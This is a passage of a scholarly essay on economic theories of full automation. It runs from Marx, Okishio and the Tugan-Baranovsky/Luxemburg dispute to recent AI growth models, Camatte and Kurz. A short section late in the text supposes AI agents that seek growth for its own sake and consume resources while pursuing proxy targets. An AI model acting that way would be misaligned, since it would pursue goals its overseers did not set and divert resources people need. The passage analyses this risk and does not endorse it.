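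If the owners gave up gold and wheat and put all 56 computers into making computers, they would have 112 after one period, 224 after two and 57,344 after ten. Cockshott (2002), writing on a mailing list about political economy, identified this 100 per cent as the economy's potential von Neumann growth rate. In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann had modelled an economy in which goods produce goods, and asked how fast all of them could grow together. He found that the fastest possible rate equals the rate of interest, which in his model is also the rate of profit. Owners who consume part of their profit get proportionally less growth:

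growth rate = share of profit reinvested × rate of profit

If the owners consumed half their profit, the stock of computers would grow by 50 per cent each period. So self-expanding capital without workers is at least arithmetically consistent.

### The falling rate of profit

Mandel's limit is the end point of a law that Marx set out in volume III of *Capital*. Dividing Marx's formula for the rate of profit through by wages gives

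rate of profit = rate of surplus value ÷ (organic composition + 1)

Marx expected machinery to raise the organic composition of capital and so lower the rate of profit. He called this a tendency because employers can offset it by getting more surplus value from each worker, and because better methods make machines cheaper. The best argument for the law is that the surplus from each worker is limited. The rate of profit therefore has a maximum, which it would reach if workers lived on nothing, and this maximum falls as each worker uses more constant capital.

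In 1961 Nobuo Okishio proved a theorem that is a strong argument against Marx's law of the falling rate of profit. Suppose a farm produces 100 sacks of corn, pays its workers one sack a day, and uses corn for everything else, including seed and the corn needed to build and run machines.

| Method | Corn used up | Days worked | Total cost in sacks | Rate of profit | Surplus labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
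| Old | 50 | 30 | 80 | 25% | 12 days |
| Partly automated | 65 | 10 | 75 | 33% | 7 days |
| Fully automated | 70 | 0 | 70 | 43% | None |

The farmer changes method each time because the new one is cheaper, which leaves a larger profit at the same wage. Marx was right that the maximum rate of profit, the rate if wages were zero, falls. It is 100 per cent with the old method, 54 per cent with the partly automated one and 43 per cent with the fully automated one. But the actual rate rises until it reaches the maximum, because wages take less and less of the crop. Surplus labour meanwhile shrinks to nothing. Mandel was therefore right that the mass of surplus value shrinks, but wrong to infer that profit must shrink with it.

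Okishio proved the result for an economy with many industries. He assumed that real wages stay the same, that firms adopt a method only if it cuts their costs at current prices, and that competition then equalises the rate of profit at new stable prices. He also left out machines that last for many periods. Under these conditions the new general rate of profit cannot be lower than the old one. It is higher if the improvement affects anything that goes, directly or indirectly, into what workers consume. Pack credits Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz with making the same point half a century earlier.

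The assumption about wages matters most. If the partly automated farm had to pay two sacks a day, its profit would fall to about 18 per cent. So the theorem proves only that cheaper methods don't lower profits by themselves, not that profits will rise. Once there are no workers, higher wages can no longer lower profit.

The economist Anwar Shaikh objected that long-lasting machines change how firms invest. A mill with £100 invested that spends £80 a year to make cloth worth £100 earns 20 per cent. A mill with £200 invested that spends £75 to make the same cloth earns 12.5 per cent. If a price war cut the cloth's price to £78, the first mill would lose £2 a year and the second would make £3. Fear of such a war could drive owners to build the second mill despite its lower return. If they choose by expected return, they will not build it, and Okishio's conclusion stands.

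The most radical reply comes from the temporal school, which objects that Okishio uses the same prices for inputs and outputs. A farmer buys inputs first and sells the crop later, and if methods keep improving, prices may fall in between. The partly automated farm might spend £75 when corn costs £1 a sack and then sell 100 sacks at 75p each. It has grown 25 more sacks than it used up but made no money.

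Bhandari (2002), in *Sraffa/von neumann and falling rate of profit*, pointed out that this school, like Shaikh and the economist Fred Moseley, would find no profit in Pack's economy. Cockshott asked what prices could produce that result. On the temporal account, prices would have to keep falling. With no labour to add new value, 28 computers worth 1 each become 56 worth one half each, so their total value is still 28.

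But an owner can use one computer to make either two computers or three units of gold, so two computers must trade for three units of gold in every period. If gold is money, the price of a computer stays constant and the owner makes a 100 per cent profit. The price halves only if one measures it in labour time, and there is no reason to do so in an economy where nobody works.

### Growth models in which machines can do any job

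Economists have recently reached similar conclusions without a theory of value. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers with enough computing power will eventually be able to do every kind of work, and that computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which does not have to expand for the economy to grow. In the long run computers do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Output then grows in step with computing power.

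People can still earn wages in this economy, because computing power is scarce and their work saves some of it. Their pay can never exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Suppose 100 workers can each do the work of 10 units of computing power, and a unit earns £2 a day. Each worker earns £20. If computers supply 1,000 units, the workers receive half of all income. If computers supply 99,000 units, the workers receive 1 per cent, although each still earns £20. As computing power grows, labour's share of income approaches zero and almost all income goes to the owners of computers.

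This could take a long time, even by the figures Restrepo cites. An estimate for 2023 put the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, compared with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, so they could replace at most 100,000 brains. To match 8 billion brains, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times, or fewer if better software reduced the computing power needed for each job.

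Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI, although particular groups could lose. If total wages did fall below that level, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce things in the old way and earn what they used to. He points out that this argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers who wanted to farm in such a zone would need land, and a company might outbid them for it to build a data centre. Restrepo expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful too, and even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, though that would be little help to people who own no land.

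Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, summarise Restrepo's result as growth that AI has decoupled from human labour. In his model, people still own the computers and consume the output, so growth is not decoupled from human ownership or consumption. Restrepo also leaves out accumulation, Marx's main concern, because he takes the growth of computing power as given and does not explain why anyone would keep building more.

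Trammell and Patel bring back saving and investment in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They observe that capital has needed labour until now. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. This has helped to keep capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 per cent. With full automation, a new robot no longer needs a worker, so its return need not fall as robots multiply. Capital's share then tends towards 100 per cent, and growth depends on how much the owners reinvest, as in Pack's economy.

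They define full automation more loosely than he does. Machines must be able to make every good or a close substitute for it, and capital must be abundant, but people may still work, even for very high wages. Over time, nearly all wealth goes to those who start out richest, save the most and invest for long-run growth, or to their heirs. Nobody can catch up by working, because wages are too small a part of income.

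Pack's computers need no land. If each needed a site, and there were only 896 sites, the 56 computers would fill them after doubling four times. Tenants would then compete for sites and pay up to one computer in rent, because a site lets its tenant turn one computer into two. The landlords could take the entire profit. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now receive about 5 per cent of the world's income. They think this share may stay low for a long time, but expect it to rise towards 100 per cent if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the planet. Capital would then be as automatic as before, but most of the income would go to landowners.

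In a reply titled *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separated several assumptions that the argument combines, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters because machines have to replace themselves before they can add anything. Trammell and Patel cite a finding that the chips used for AI lose about 30 per cent of their value a year. In Dmitriev's terms, a machine that wore out before it helped build another would leave its owner with no profit, even if it could do any job.

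Other models differ on how certain the outcome is. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) study an economy that gradually automates every task, and find that even there capital owners receive all income only under a certain condition. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent whether tasks complement or can replace one another.

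A hospital needs both diagnosis and nursing, so when machines make diagnosis cheap, it spends a larger share of its budget on nurses. That protects labour's share until machines take over nursing as well. If cheap machine work can instead replace human work, spending shifts to the machines even while people keep some tasks of their own.

These results all describe the long run. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030, when AI automates only part of cognitive work and the people it displaces look for other jobs. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. An economy can be moving toward the long-run result and still look much like the present one for years.

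### Whether it would still be capitalism

In these growth models some people may still have jobs, but in Pack's economy nobody does. Pack asks whether such a society is capitalist but does not settle the question. Private owners hold the means of production and sell goods for a profit, which suggests that it is. But there is no market for labour-power, and for Marx capital was a relation between owners and people who have to sell their labour-power. Morris-Suzuki likewise counts an economy as capitalist only if it exploits wage labour. By that definition full automation would end capitalism, as Mandel said, but this could happen without the owners losing any money.

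Cockshott defends Marx in a similar way. He says that the labour theory of value does not apply where there is no labour, so Pack's example does not contradict it. This is reasonable, but it means the theory cannot support Mandel's forecast that profits will vanish in a fully automated economy.

Profit in such an economy comes from ownership. In an earlier post to the same list, Bhandari (1999) described profit as the share of net output that owners can demand by right, a view he linked to Roemer's criticism of unequal ownership. The inequality is clear in Pack's example, where anyone who owns no computers has to live on charity or theft. The owners buy the gold and wheat from one another. Whether an economy could also do without consumers is a separate dispute.

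It is less clear whether the owners would still have to accumulate. In Pack's model, owners consume all their profit and the economy stays the same size forever. An owner who doesn't reinvest is in no danger, because no rival has a better method. In Marx's account, firms must expand or fail because their rivals adopt better methods, so the pressure would return only if the machines also did research, as they do when Restrepo extends his model to science. For Trammell and Patel, accumulation doesn't depend on this pressure, because owners who choose to save outgrow the others until they own almost everything.

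Private ownership may not be necessary either. Trammell and Patel point out in a note that a state could own all the capital while AI entrepreneurs competed to use it, each using only the prices and local facts relevant to its business. Citizens would receive an income and decide what to consume, but not how to produce it. Trammell and Patel call this arrangement communist only because the state would own the capital.

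## The dispute over accumulation without consumers

The owners in Pack's economy employ nobody, but they still buy gold and wheat from one another. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky (1865–1919) had argued long before that even these purchases could shrink while the economy kept growing, because industries that make machines and materials can sell to each other. He took the idea from tables in volume II of *Capital*, and Marxists were still attacking the idea thirty years later.

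### Marx's two departments

Marx divides the economy into Department I, which makes means of production such as machines and coal, and Department II, which makes consumer goods. He then works out who has to buy what from whom.

In the simplest case, owners spend all their surplus value on themselves and the economy stays the same size. Department I uses 4,000 of constant capital, pays 1,000 in wages and makes 1,000 of surplus value, and Department II has half as much of each. The people in Department I have 2,000 to spend and cannot eat machines, so they buy consumer goods from Department II. Department II has used up 2,000 of machines and materials, so it buys replacements from Department I. The two purchases have to match:

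wages in I + surplus value in I = constant capital in II

For a growing economy, Marx starts from different proportions.

| | Constant capital | Wages | Surplus value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department I, first year | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Department II, first year | 1,500 | 750 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Department I, second year | 4,400 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 6,600 |
| Department II, second year | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |

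The owners in Department I now consume only 500 of their surplus value. They invest the other 500, of which 400 goes on machines and materials and 100 on extra wages. Department I therefore buys 1,600 of consumer goods, made up of the old wages, the extra wages and the owners' own 500. Department II has to buy the same amount of means of production, so it replaces its 1,500 and adds 100. The condition becomes

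wages + extra wages + owners' consumption in I = old + added constant capital in II

After the second year, the total product grows by 10 per cent a year. Workers and owners also consume more each year, but only because Marx assumes that the owners in Department I keep consuming half their surplus value. The condition itself requires the two departments to stay in proportion, but doesn't set how much anyone has to consume.

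### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Tugan-Baranovsky built his theory on that gap. *Tugan-Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism* (Burlamaqui, 2025) explains that he rejected Marx's theory of value and held that machines and workers play the same part in creating profit. He also thought that economists of every school were wrong to assume that consumption limits production. That would be true of an economy run to meet people's needs, but he classed capitalism with slavery and feudalism as an "antagonistic" system, in which the worker is one of the means of production.

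He argued that when a machine replaces a worker, shops sell less bread, but the machine needs fuel and lubricating oil. When an owner invests money he used to spend on himself, he buys machines instead of dinners. In both cases, demand shifts from one kind of good to another without shrinking.

Tugan-Baranovsky then took the argument to its limit, in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* to ridicule it. In the passage, machines have replaced every worker except one, who keeps all of them running and produces new machines, along with consumer goods for the capitalists. "The working class will disappear", Tugan-Baranovsky wrote, yet everything still sells. If the capitalists prefer accumulating to consuming, the economy makes fewer consumer goods and produces coal and iron in order to produce more coal and iron, until the minerals run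 out. He admitted that this might sound like utter nonsense but insisted that it was true.

This is an early and unusually explicit model of a decoupled economy. It needs almost no workers and fewer and fewer consumers. But it still has owners, and it takes the coal-and-iron path only because they choose to restrict their own consumption.

Suppose each ton of iron used up yields either 1.5 tons of new iron or consumer goods worth 1.5 tons, and the last worker's wage is too small to count. The owners start with 100 tons and put less into consumer goods each year.

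| Year | Iron used to make iron | Iron used to make consumer goods | Iron produced | Consumer goods produced | Total product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| 2 | 108 | 12 | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| 3 | 156 | 6 | 234 | 9 | 243 |

The owners use all of each year's iron in the following year, and they consume all the consumer goods, so nothing goes unsold. In the third year the economy produces 62 per cent more than in the first, and people consume 70 per cent less. Von Neumann's 1937 model later gave the general conditions for goods to multiply in this way.

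### What the sums prove

The revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg replied in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) that such growth could continue only until the ink and paper ran out. She complained that Tugan-Baranovsky had copied Marx's scheme with different figures and treated the result as proof of how real economies behave. She also asked why anyone would want to expand production this way. She was questioning both whether anyone would buy the goods and, separately, whether the buyers would have any reason to keep buying.

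Luxemburg was right that a table cannot show where capitalism is heading. But she also claimed that an economy of only capitalists and workers could never sell its growing surplus. She believed it needed outside buyers, such as peasants and colonies, and saw this need as the root of imperialism. A table can refute the claim that growth is impossible without outside buyers by giving one consistent example of it.

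Luxemburg tried to show that the arithmetic of Marx's schemes fails once technology improves. She took one scheme and raised the ratio of constant to variable capital from 5:1 to 6:1, 7:1 and then 8:1. Consumer goods worth 16, 45 and 88 went unsold in successive years, but in the same years her economy was short of means of production by exactly the same amounts. It had enough demand but had produced the wrong mixture of goods, which was the only cause of crises that Tugan-Baranovsky recognised. She answered that the physical form of the surplus restricts what its owners can do with it. Owners can't turn unsold coats into machines, but coat-makers can invest their money in steel the next year.

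The German Marxist Karl Kautsky raised a better objection to the arithmetic. Tugan-Baranovsky, he pointed out, had shown consumption falling only when owners who used to consume their whole surplus begin to invest part of it. Consumption can keep falling in a growing economy only if somebody keeps choosing to devote a smaller share of output to it. The economy in the table avoids Kautsky's objection only because its owners do this every year. If they had kept a tenth of their iron for consumer goods in the third year, as they did in the second, consumption would have risen from 18 to 24.3.

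Tugan-Baranovsky's one piece of empirical evidence was that in every industrial country, the industries making means of production were growing faster than those making consumer goods. Luxemburg accepted this but rejected what he inferred from it. She argued that whenever people get better at producing things, more of their work goes into tools and materials and less into the final step. She expected this shift to be even stronger in a socialist economy, which would also use labour-saving machines that capitalist firms reject because hiring workers is cheaper.

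This is her strongest reply, and it applies equally to current claims about data centres. A country that puts a growing share of its effort into machinery may be neglecting its consumers or preparing to supply them with far more, and the share alone does not show which.

### Shirts and a flood of goods

Kautsky thought that Tugan-Baranovsky had overlooked that a chain of production, however long, ends with a consumer. A peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of firms had a part in making one shirt, including those that made the rails, steam engines and trucks that carried the cotton to port. Most of these firms never handled a shirt, but they depended on people buying shirts. An old industrial country could expand its machine-building much faster than its consumer industries because other countries used the machines to make consumer goods.

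Burlamaqui defends Tugan-Baranovsky by citing the rapid growth of Japan, South Korea, Brazil and China, where investment drove growth and household incomes lagged behind. Those cases show that investment can create markets for a long time. But these countries' steelworks supplied firms making cars, ships and household appliances, many of them for export, so Kautsky's description fits these cases too.

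Kautsky is wrong to treat this as a necessity. Much iron goes toward making shirts because firms choose to produce the things needed to make them. Iron can also go into mining machines that dig more ore, and nothing in the technology requires this cycle ever to yield consumer goods.

Bukharin, an economist and a leader of the Russian Revolution, tried to rule out that possibility with a dilemma. If the coal and iron eventually supply textile mills and breweries, a "Mont Blanc" of consumer goods will reach a market that cannot absorb it. If they never do, he wrote, the last worker might as well spend all day spitting at the ceiling.

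The flood of consumer goods is a danger but not a certainty. At the end of the third year, the owners in the table have 234 tons of iron. If they put all of it into consumer goods, they would have 351 units to sell, compared with 9 the year before. The owners would be ruined if nobody could buy these goods, but they can avoid this by continuing to make iron. Bukharin replied that machines are built for particular jobs. This is true, since a loom cannot smelt ore, and it limits how quickly an economy could stop producing for consumers. His other argument, that producing the extra fuel would require extra miners who would buy consumer goods, fails once machines do the mining.

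The second half of the dilemma assumes that iron is worthless unless it becomes a consumer good. Here Bukharin caught his opponent in a contradiction, because Tugan-Baranovsky himself accepted a theory in which coal gets its value from the usefulness of what people make with it. Even so, an owner with 234 tons of iron could turn it into 351 units of consumer goods, and he may value that option all his life without ever using it.

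Bukharin also helped Tugan-Baranovsky's case by conceding that general overproduction would be impossible in a closed circle of coal and iron, since too much iron means too little coal. This concession goes too far, because if the mine and the ironworks both hold on to their money, both will have unsold stock. Bukharin missed this case, in which a circle without consumers would break down, because he had left money out earlier in his argument.

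He made a stronger point when he quoted Lenin's remark that a certain level of consumption is itself "one of the elements of proportion". Suppose the firms in the table expected to sell 30 units of consumer goods again in the second year. The owners want only 18, so 12 go unsold, even though total demand for goods has risen. Firms have time to adjust if consumption falls gradually, but a sudden fall can bankrupt them.

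### Who spends the profits after AI layoffs

Economists have recently returned to this problem because the workers AI replaces are also customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms that can see demand collapsing would not stop laying workers off in time. They argue that each firm keeps all the savings from a layoff but shares the lost sales with its rivals.

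An industry might have ten equal firms, each paying a worker £100 for a task. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI does the task for 30 per cent of the wage, so a firm that replaces its worker saves £70. The dismissed worker replaces 30 per cent of her lost pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, so her income falls by £70 and the industry's sales fall by £35. The firm that dismissed her loses only £3.50 of those sales, and its nine rivals together lose the other £31.50.

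Each further task is harder to automate, so firms stop at some point. But with these figures they automate almost twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. If AI cost £80 a task, the outcome would be worse. A firm that automated a task would save £20 and lose £3.50 in sales, so it would still gain, but the ten firms together would save £20 and lose £35. If every task were equally easy to automate, the firms would dismiss all their workers and all end up poorer. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

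In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's goods. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the problem disappears if

share of extra profit that owners spend in the industry ≥ sales lost per task ÷ cost saved per task

If AI costs £30 a task, owners save £70 and would have to spend half of it, or £35. If AI costs £80, they save only £20 a task, so they cannot spend £35 out of what they save.

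Tugan-Baranovsky would have objected that owners have other things to buy. An owner who spends the £70 on chips and power stations moves demand to industries that the model leaves out, rather than destroying it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that including more industries would make matters worse, since dismissed workers cut their spending everywhere. That follows only if the owners' purchases elsewhere do not make up for those cuts.

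Consumption by owners probably would not replace consumption by workers. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, a working paper of May 2026, divides households into two groups and calculates that a dollar of "capitalized AI rent", which it treats as a gain in wealth, adds about 1.6 cents to consumer demand.

This kind of gain is mostly a rise in the value of shares, so the other 98.4 cents are not idle cash. Still, if owners consume so little of what they gain, investment has to replace most of workers' lost spending.

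Whether total demand falls depends on what the owner does with the £70. If he buys machines with it, total demand holds up, though restaurants lose customers and chipmakers gain them. If he keeps it as idle money, total demand falls, and Tugan-Baranovsky's argument fails for the same reason as Bukharin's seesaw. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cheaper technology would normally raise profits. They add that layoffs are not yet large enough for this pattern to show.

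They also argue that an unconditional basic income would raise sales without changing any firm's reason to automate. They instead propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is £31.50 in the example.

### For whose sake

Luxemburg's other objection was about the capitalists' motive for expanding production. She asked for whose sake they expand it if they neither consume the surplus nor produce it for anyone else. She argued that they would have to be "fanatical supporters" of production for its own sake, riding a "merry-go-round in thin air".

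Bukharin answered that this is the wrong kind of question. The falling rate of profit serves nobody's interests, yet Marxists, including Luxemburg, believed in it because it results from what many capitalists do for their own separate reasons. He was right that an economy does not need a purpose, but each purchase needs a buyer with some reason to buy. Marx had already given two such reasons, the wish for more money and the fear of rivals.

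Firms can have such reasons without having needs. In a loop of mines, steelworks and machine-makers, each firm buys because it expects to sell, so the loop lasts only as long as each firm expects the next to keep buying. People go on buying food in a slump, which keeps demand from falling to zero, but a mine that is unsure of its future sales can stop ordering machines altogether.

An AI agent that sought growth for its own sake would be the fanatic whom Luxemburg thought absurd, and it would need no final consumer to give it a reason to expand. Such agents could start as a minority, since those that reinvested everything would come to own most of the capital, as the most patient owners do in Trammell and Patel's account. It is uncertain whether actual agents would seek growth. Hadfield (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, points out that developers train today's agents instead of writing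 their goals by hand, so nobody can be sure what they are optimising.

Agents might also become consumers of a kind. In the simulations of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that need energy to keep running produce goods, trade and support one another without being instructed to. The need for energy is built into the environment, so the experiment does not show that agents would develop needs unprompted, but it does show how Kautsky's chain could end with something other than a person. If a firm owns an agent, the agent's electricity is a means of production, like coal for a steam engine. If the agent earns and spends its own money, the same electricity is a consumer good, and Marx's two departments can balance without people buying consumer goods.

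People might gain little from trading with such agents. The model in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) implies that, in every equilibrium, agents more powerful than both humans and weaker AI benefit neither group economically. This result comes from one model of who buys from whom, and it does not show whether people would be worse off than before.

Production without consumers could harm people if the agents used things that people need. Bukharin dismissed such production as economically meaningless, but the spitting worker in his example does no harm, whereas a coal-and-iron economy uses up coal and iron. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy" in which output rises sharply while autonomous systems consume real resources pursuing targets that only approximate what people want. It presents this as avoidable if people invest enough in checking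 what the systems do.

Someone may therefore have to impose as a rule what Kautsky and Bukharin took to be a fact about production. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) defines the aim of a fully automated economy as maximising what people consume, weighted by the prices they pay. Goods that only industry uses have no consumer price, so the model assigns them a "shadow price" based on what they contribute to consumption. Iron used only to make more iron would have a shadow price of zero. Firms seeking profit at these prices would reach the same result as a central planner.

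McAllester presents this as a design goal and warns that an economy might drift away from it as it evolves. Under this goal, people influence the economy only through what they buy. McAllester notes that the goal would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, because a person with no money cannot influence what such an economy produces.

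## Predictions that capital will outgrow human beings

Luxemburg thought it absurd that anyone would expand production for its own sake. Several later writers thought capital was already growing this way, regardless of what people wanted, and forecast what would happen to people as it grew. Their forecasts differ as much in how testable they are as in what they predict.

### Camatte's community of capital

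Jacques Camatte, a French Marxist, started from the passage on the "automatic subject". In *Capital and community*, Camatte (1976) quoted it at length in his own translation because he did not want "Marx as corrected by Roy", though Marx had revised Roy's translation himself.

Camatte also relied on a manuscript that Marx drafted for volume I but never published. In it, Marx writes that production for its own sake becomes technically indispensable only with real subsumption, once employers have reorganised the work itself. Camatte extended this idea from the workplace to the whole of society. In his account, capital has become the community in which people live, since a modern family depends on a wage, a supermarket and a pension fund rather than on land and neighbours, as a villager once did.

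In *The Wandering of Humanity*, Camatte (1973) argued that capital had "run away" from human control. In his account, automation reduces the labour in each product, so prices come to depend less on labour time. Gold stops being the standard of value. Nearly everyone becomes a wage-earner, the individual capitalist disappears, and people learn from advertising to want whatever keeps the process going.

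He saw three ways this could end, apart from the destruction of humanity, which he did not rule out. People might become accessories of an automated system while keeping an executive role in it. They might change into a new, programmable species, which would make automation unnecessary. Or capital might supply everything they desired while real enjoyment always lay in the future, an outcome he called "generalized lunacy". He expected all three tendencies to develop together.

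None of these futures is an economy without people. Camatte thought that capital would still have to draw on human activity and creativity, so in his forecast people lose their control but not necessarily their work. Free goods would not restore that control. He thought that if the system allotted products to people in return for prescribed activities, they would wish they had money again.

Camatte gave no dates, but he said that exchange was disappearing, beginning with the wage. More than fifty years later, most working people in rich countries still live on wages, which counts against him. His claim about control is harder to test. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although companies were making money from them. This looks like human control, but Camatte had already described anti-pollution measures as a way for capital to adapt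 to nature, so he could have counted the agreement in his favour. If he could treat both human control and its absence as confirmation, neither is evidence for his claim.

His later work made the forecast vaguer. Ill Will's *The Community of Capital, Part II* singles out his texts of 1973 and 1974, written when he no longer believed that the working class would overthrow capitalism but still looked towards a communist revolution. In a late interview with Il Covile, he said that capital's "autonomized form" now dominates people, rather than capital itself.

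### Kurz's crisis of value

The German theorist Robert Kurz expected the automatic subject to destroy itself. Kurz (1986), in *The Crisis of Exchange Value*, began with two of Marx's claims, that only living labour creates value and that competition makes firms save labour. Each firm gains by saving labour. If German and Japanese carmakers need less labour than English ones, they can sell more cheaply and take the English firms' customers. In Kurz's account, they collect surplus value that English workers have produced, and get richer while reducing the total surplus value on which all carmakers depend.

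Kurz thought capitalism had survived this because it kept drawing in more labour than it displaced. Industry took in people who had worked for themselves on farms and in workshops. It also created mass markets for cars and household appliances, which took huge numbers of workers to make. But by the 1960s, 70 to 90 per cent of working people in the leading industrial countries already depended on wages. Microelectronics then began to save labour in every industry at once, while the new industries it made possible employed few people from the start.

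Mandel's limit applied only when the last worker left, but Kurz thought the collapse began as soon as firms shed productive workers faster than they hired them. He dated this to the early or mid-1970s, citing as evidence that unemployment had stopped following the business cycle and kept climbing, and that the dollar had lost its link to gold. Camatte had thought the decline of gold freed capital from a restraint, whereas Kurz took it as a sign that money was losing its substance.

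In *The Apotheosis of Money*, Kurz (2012) predicted a "monetary atomic explosion" that would end production based on money. He expected a crisis lasting "perhaps several decades", with bank failures, currency reforms and surging unemployment.

Even on Marx's theory of value, a shrinking workforce need not reduce surplus value immediately. If everyone works an eight-hour day, and better methods reduce both the number of workers and the time each needs to cover his wage, each remaining worker spends more of the day producing surplus value.

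| Workers | Hours that cover each wage | Surplus hours per worker | Total hours worked | Total surplus hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 600 | 4 | 4 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| 300 | 2 | 6 | 2,400 | 1,800 |

When the workforce falls from 1,000 to 600, the total value created falls by 40 per cent, but surplus value rises by 20 per cent and only later drops below its original level. On his own premises, Kurz was right that the process has a limit, as Marx's comparison of 24 workers with two shows. But he had no reason to place that limit where the workforce starts to shrink.

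Heinrich made the same point against Kurz. Jensen reports in *The Demise of Capitalism* that Heinrich argued a capitalist cares about surplus value rather than total value, so a fall in the total is tolerable as long as the surplus from each worker keeps rising. Jensen traces their disagreement to two ideas of value. Kurz holds that value is labour embodied in each product, so removing labour removes value, while Heinrich holds that it is a relation between one producer's labour and society's total labour, which people establish through exchange. Norbert Trenkle, who belongs to Kurz's school, objected that Heinrich's view separates exchange from production. But the case in the middle row of the table is a reply to Kurz even if his idea of value is correct.

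Kurz also suspected that work on technology shared by many industries adds to material wealth but creates no value, because nobody can assign that work to a particular product. Engineers might, for instance, design a control module and license it to makers of quite different products. Morris-Suzuki had treated similar work as the main new source of surplus value. An AI model used in thousands of businesses fits Kurz's description better than any technology of 1986, though his argument gives no reason why a firm could not profit from licensing it.

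### Kurz's dates and what happened

Kurz wrote that even some mainstream economists saw a trend towards "apocalyptic unemployment figures" by the end of the century. In 2000, unemployment in the United States was about 4 per cent, the lowest for thirty years. The forecast seemed more accurate in Germany for a while, as about five million people were registered as unemployed in early 2005, but that number more than halved over the next fourteen years.

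His claim that industry had run out of new workers to recruit held up less well. It was plausible for western Europe, but he applied it to capitalism as a whole. In the following decades, hundreds of millions of people in China left farming for factories, building sites and service jobs.

The financial part of Kurz's forecast was more accurate. Jensen describes the crash of 2008 as a classic case for Kurz's theory. Large banks failed, as Kurz had said they would, but governments rescued many others and people went on producing for money. Jensen thinks the COVID-19 crisis fits the theory less well because it spread through health care and the environment as well as the economy. Five decades have passed since Kurz's turning point, and each time a defender of the theory allows the crisis more time, the original date becomes less informative.

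Sympathetic readers have moved the date or softened the prediction. Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx After Marxism*, defends the idea that automation will bring down the production of value, but says the date of the final collapse cannot be predicted. He thinks the crisis has been visible only since about 2000.

Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, keeps the direction of Kurz's argument but drops the prediction of collapse. He accepts that people have greatly exaggerated the scale and pace of job losses from robots. He sees a slow decline in the quality of work, with stagnant wages, too few hours and insecure contracts. Many countries in the global South lost industrial jobs before they became rich, which left people in informal work. Firms still hire displaced workers, but on worse terms, because runaway productivity growth also weakens the economic growth that would create new jobs. This account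 fits the employment record since 1986 much better than the prediction of mass unemployment does. It is also a weaker claim, since an economy can keep employing people on poor terms for a very long time.

Heinrich objected more personally that Kurz's theory was a modernised philosophy of history that gave meaning to opponents of the existing order. Exit!'s *Kurz Krise Kritik II* (2025), from the group that continues Kurz's work, complains that such critics treat an economic theory as a way of coping with disappointment. The complaint is fair, because the unemployment figures bear on whether Kurz was right and his motives do not.

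The group now applies the theory to AI in two texts from Exit! in English. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI mostly creates insecure work and helps governments and firms manage people during the crisis. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Artificial Jobs* predicts that an AI bubble will burst and the firms that use the technology most efficiently will survive, but doubts that stable growth can follow. It cites an MIT study in which 95 per cent of business uses of generative AI were unprofitable. This finding is weak evidence about the long run because the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly.

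Exit! in English's *On the Altar of the Techno Gods* (2026) says that OpenAI hoards wafers for memory chips, buying around 900,000 every month and storing them unfinished. If so, OpenAI may be wasting money or trying to keep the chips from its rivals, but neither would show that the economy is running out of labour to exploit.

Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, also sees the surge in AI investment as a response to crisis rather than the start of a new productive era. He bases this on falling profitability and American decline, and his argument doesn't require Kurz's final limit. An AI crash would be poor evidence for Kurz in particular, since many theories predict one. Kurz's theory would be weakened if profits rose for several decades while the workforce shrank, or if new industries hired as many people as automation displaced.

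*Productive labour, technological development and the collapse of value* (2026), an article in *Capital & Class*, still counts Kurz's thesis among the more radical ones inspired by Marx's 1858 notebooks.

### Land's identity of capitalism and AI

The English philosopher Nick Land wants the process that Camatte and Kurz feared. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that this identity had been his only real question for twenty years. By "teleological" he means that capitalism and AI are heading for the same end.

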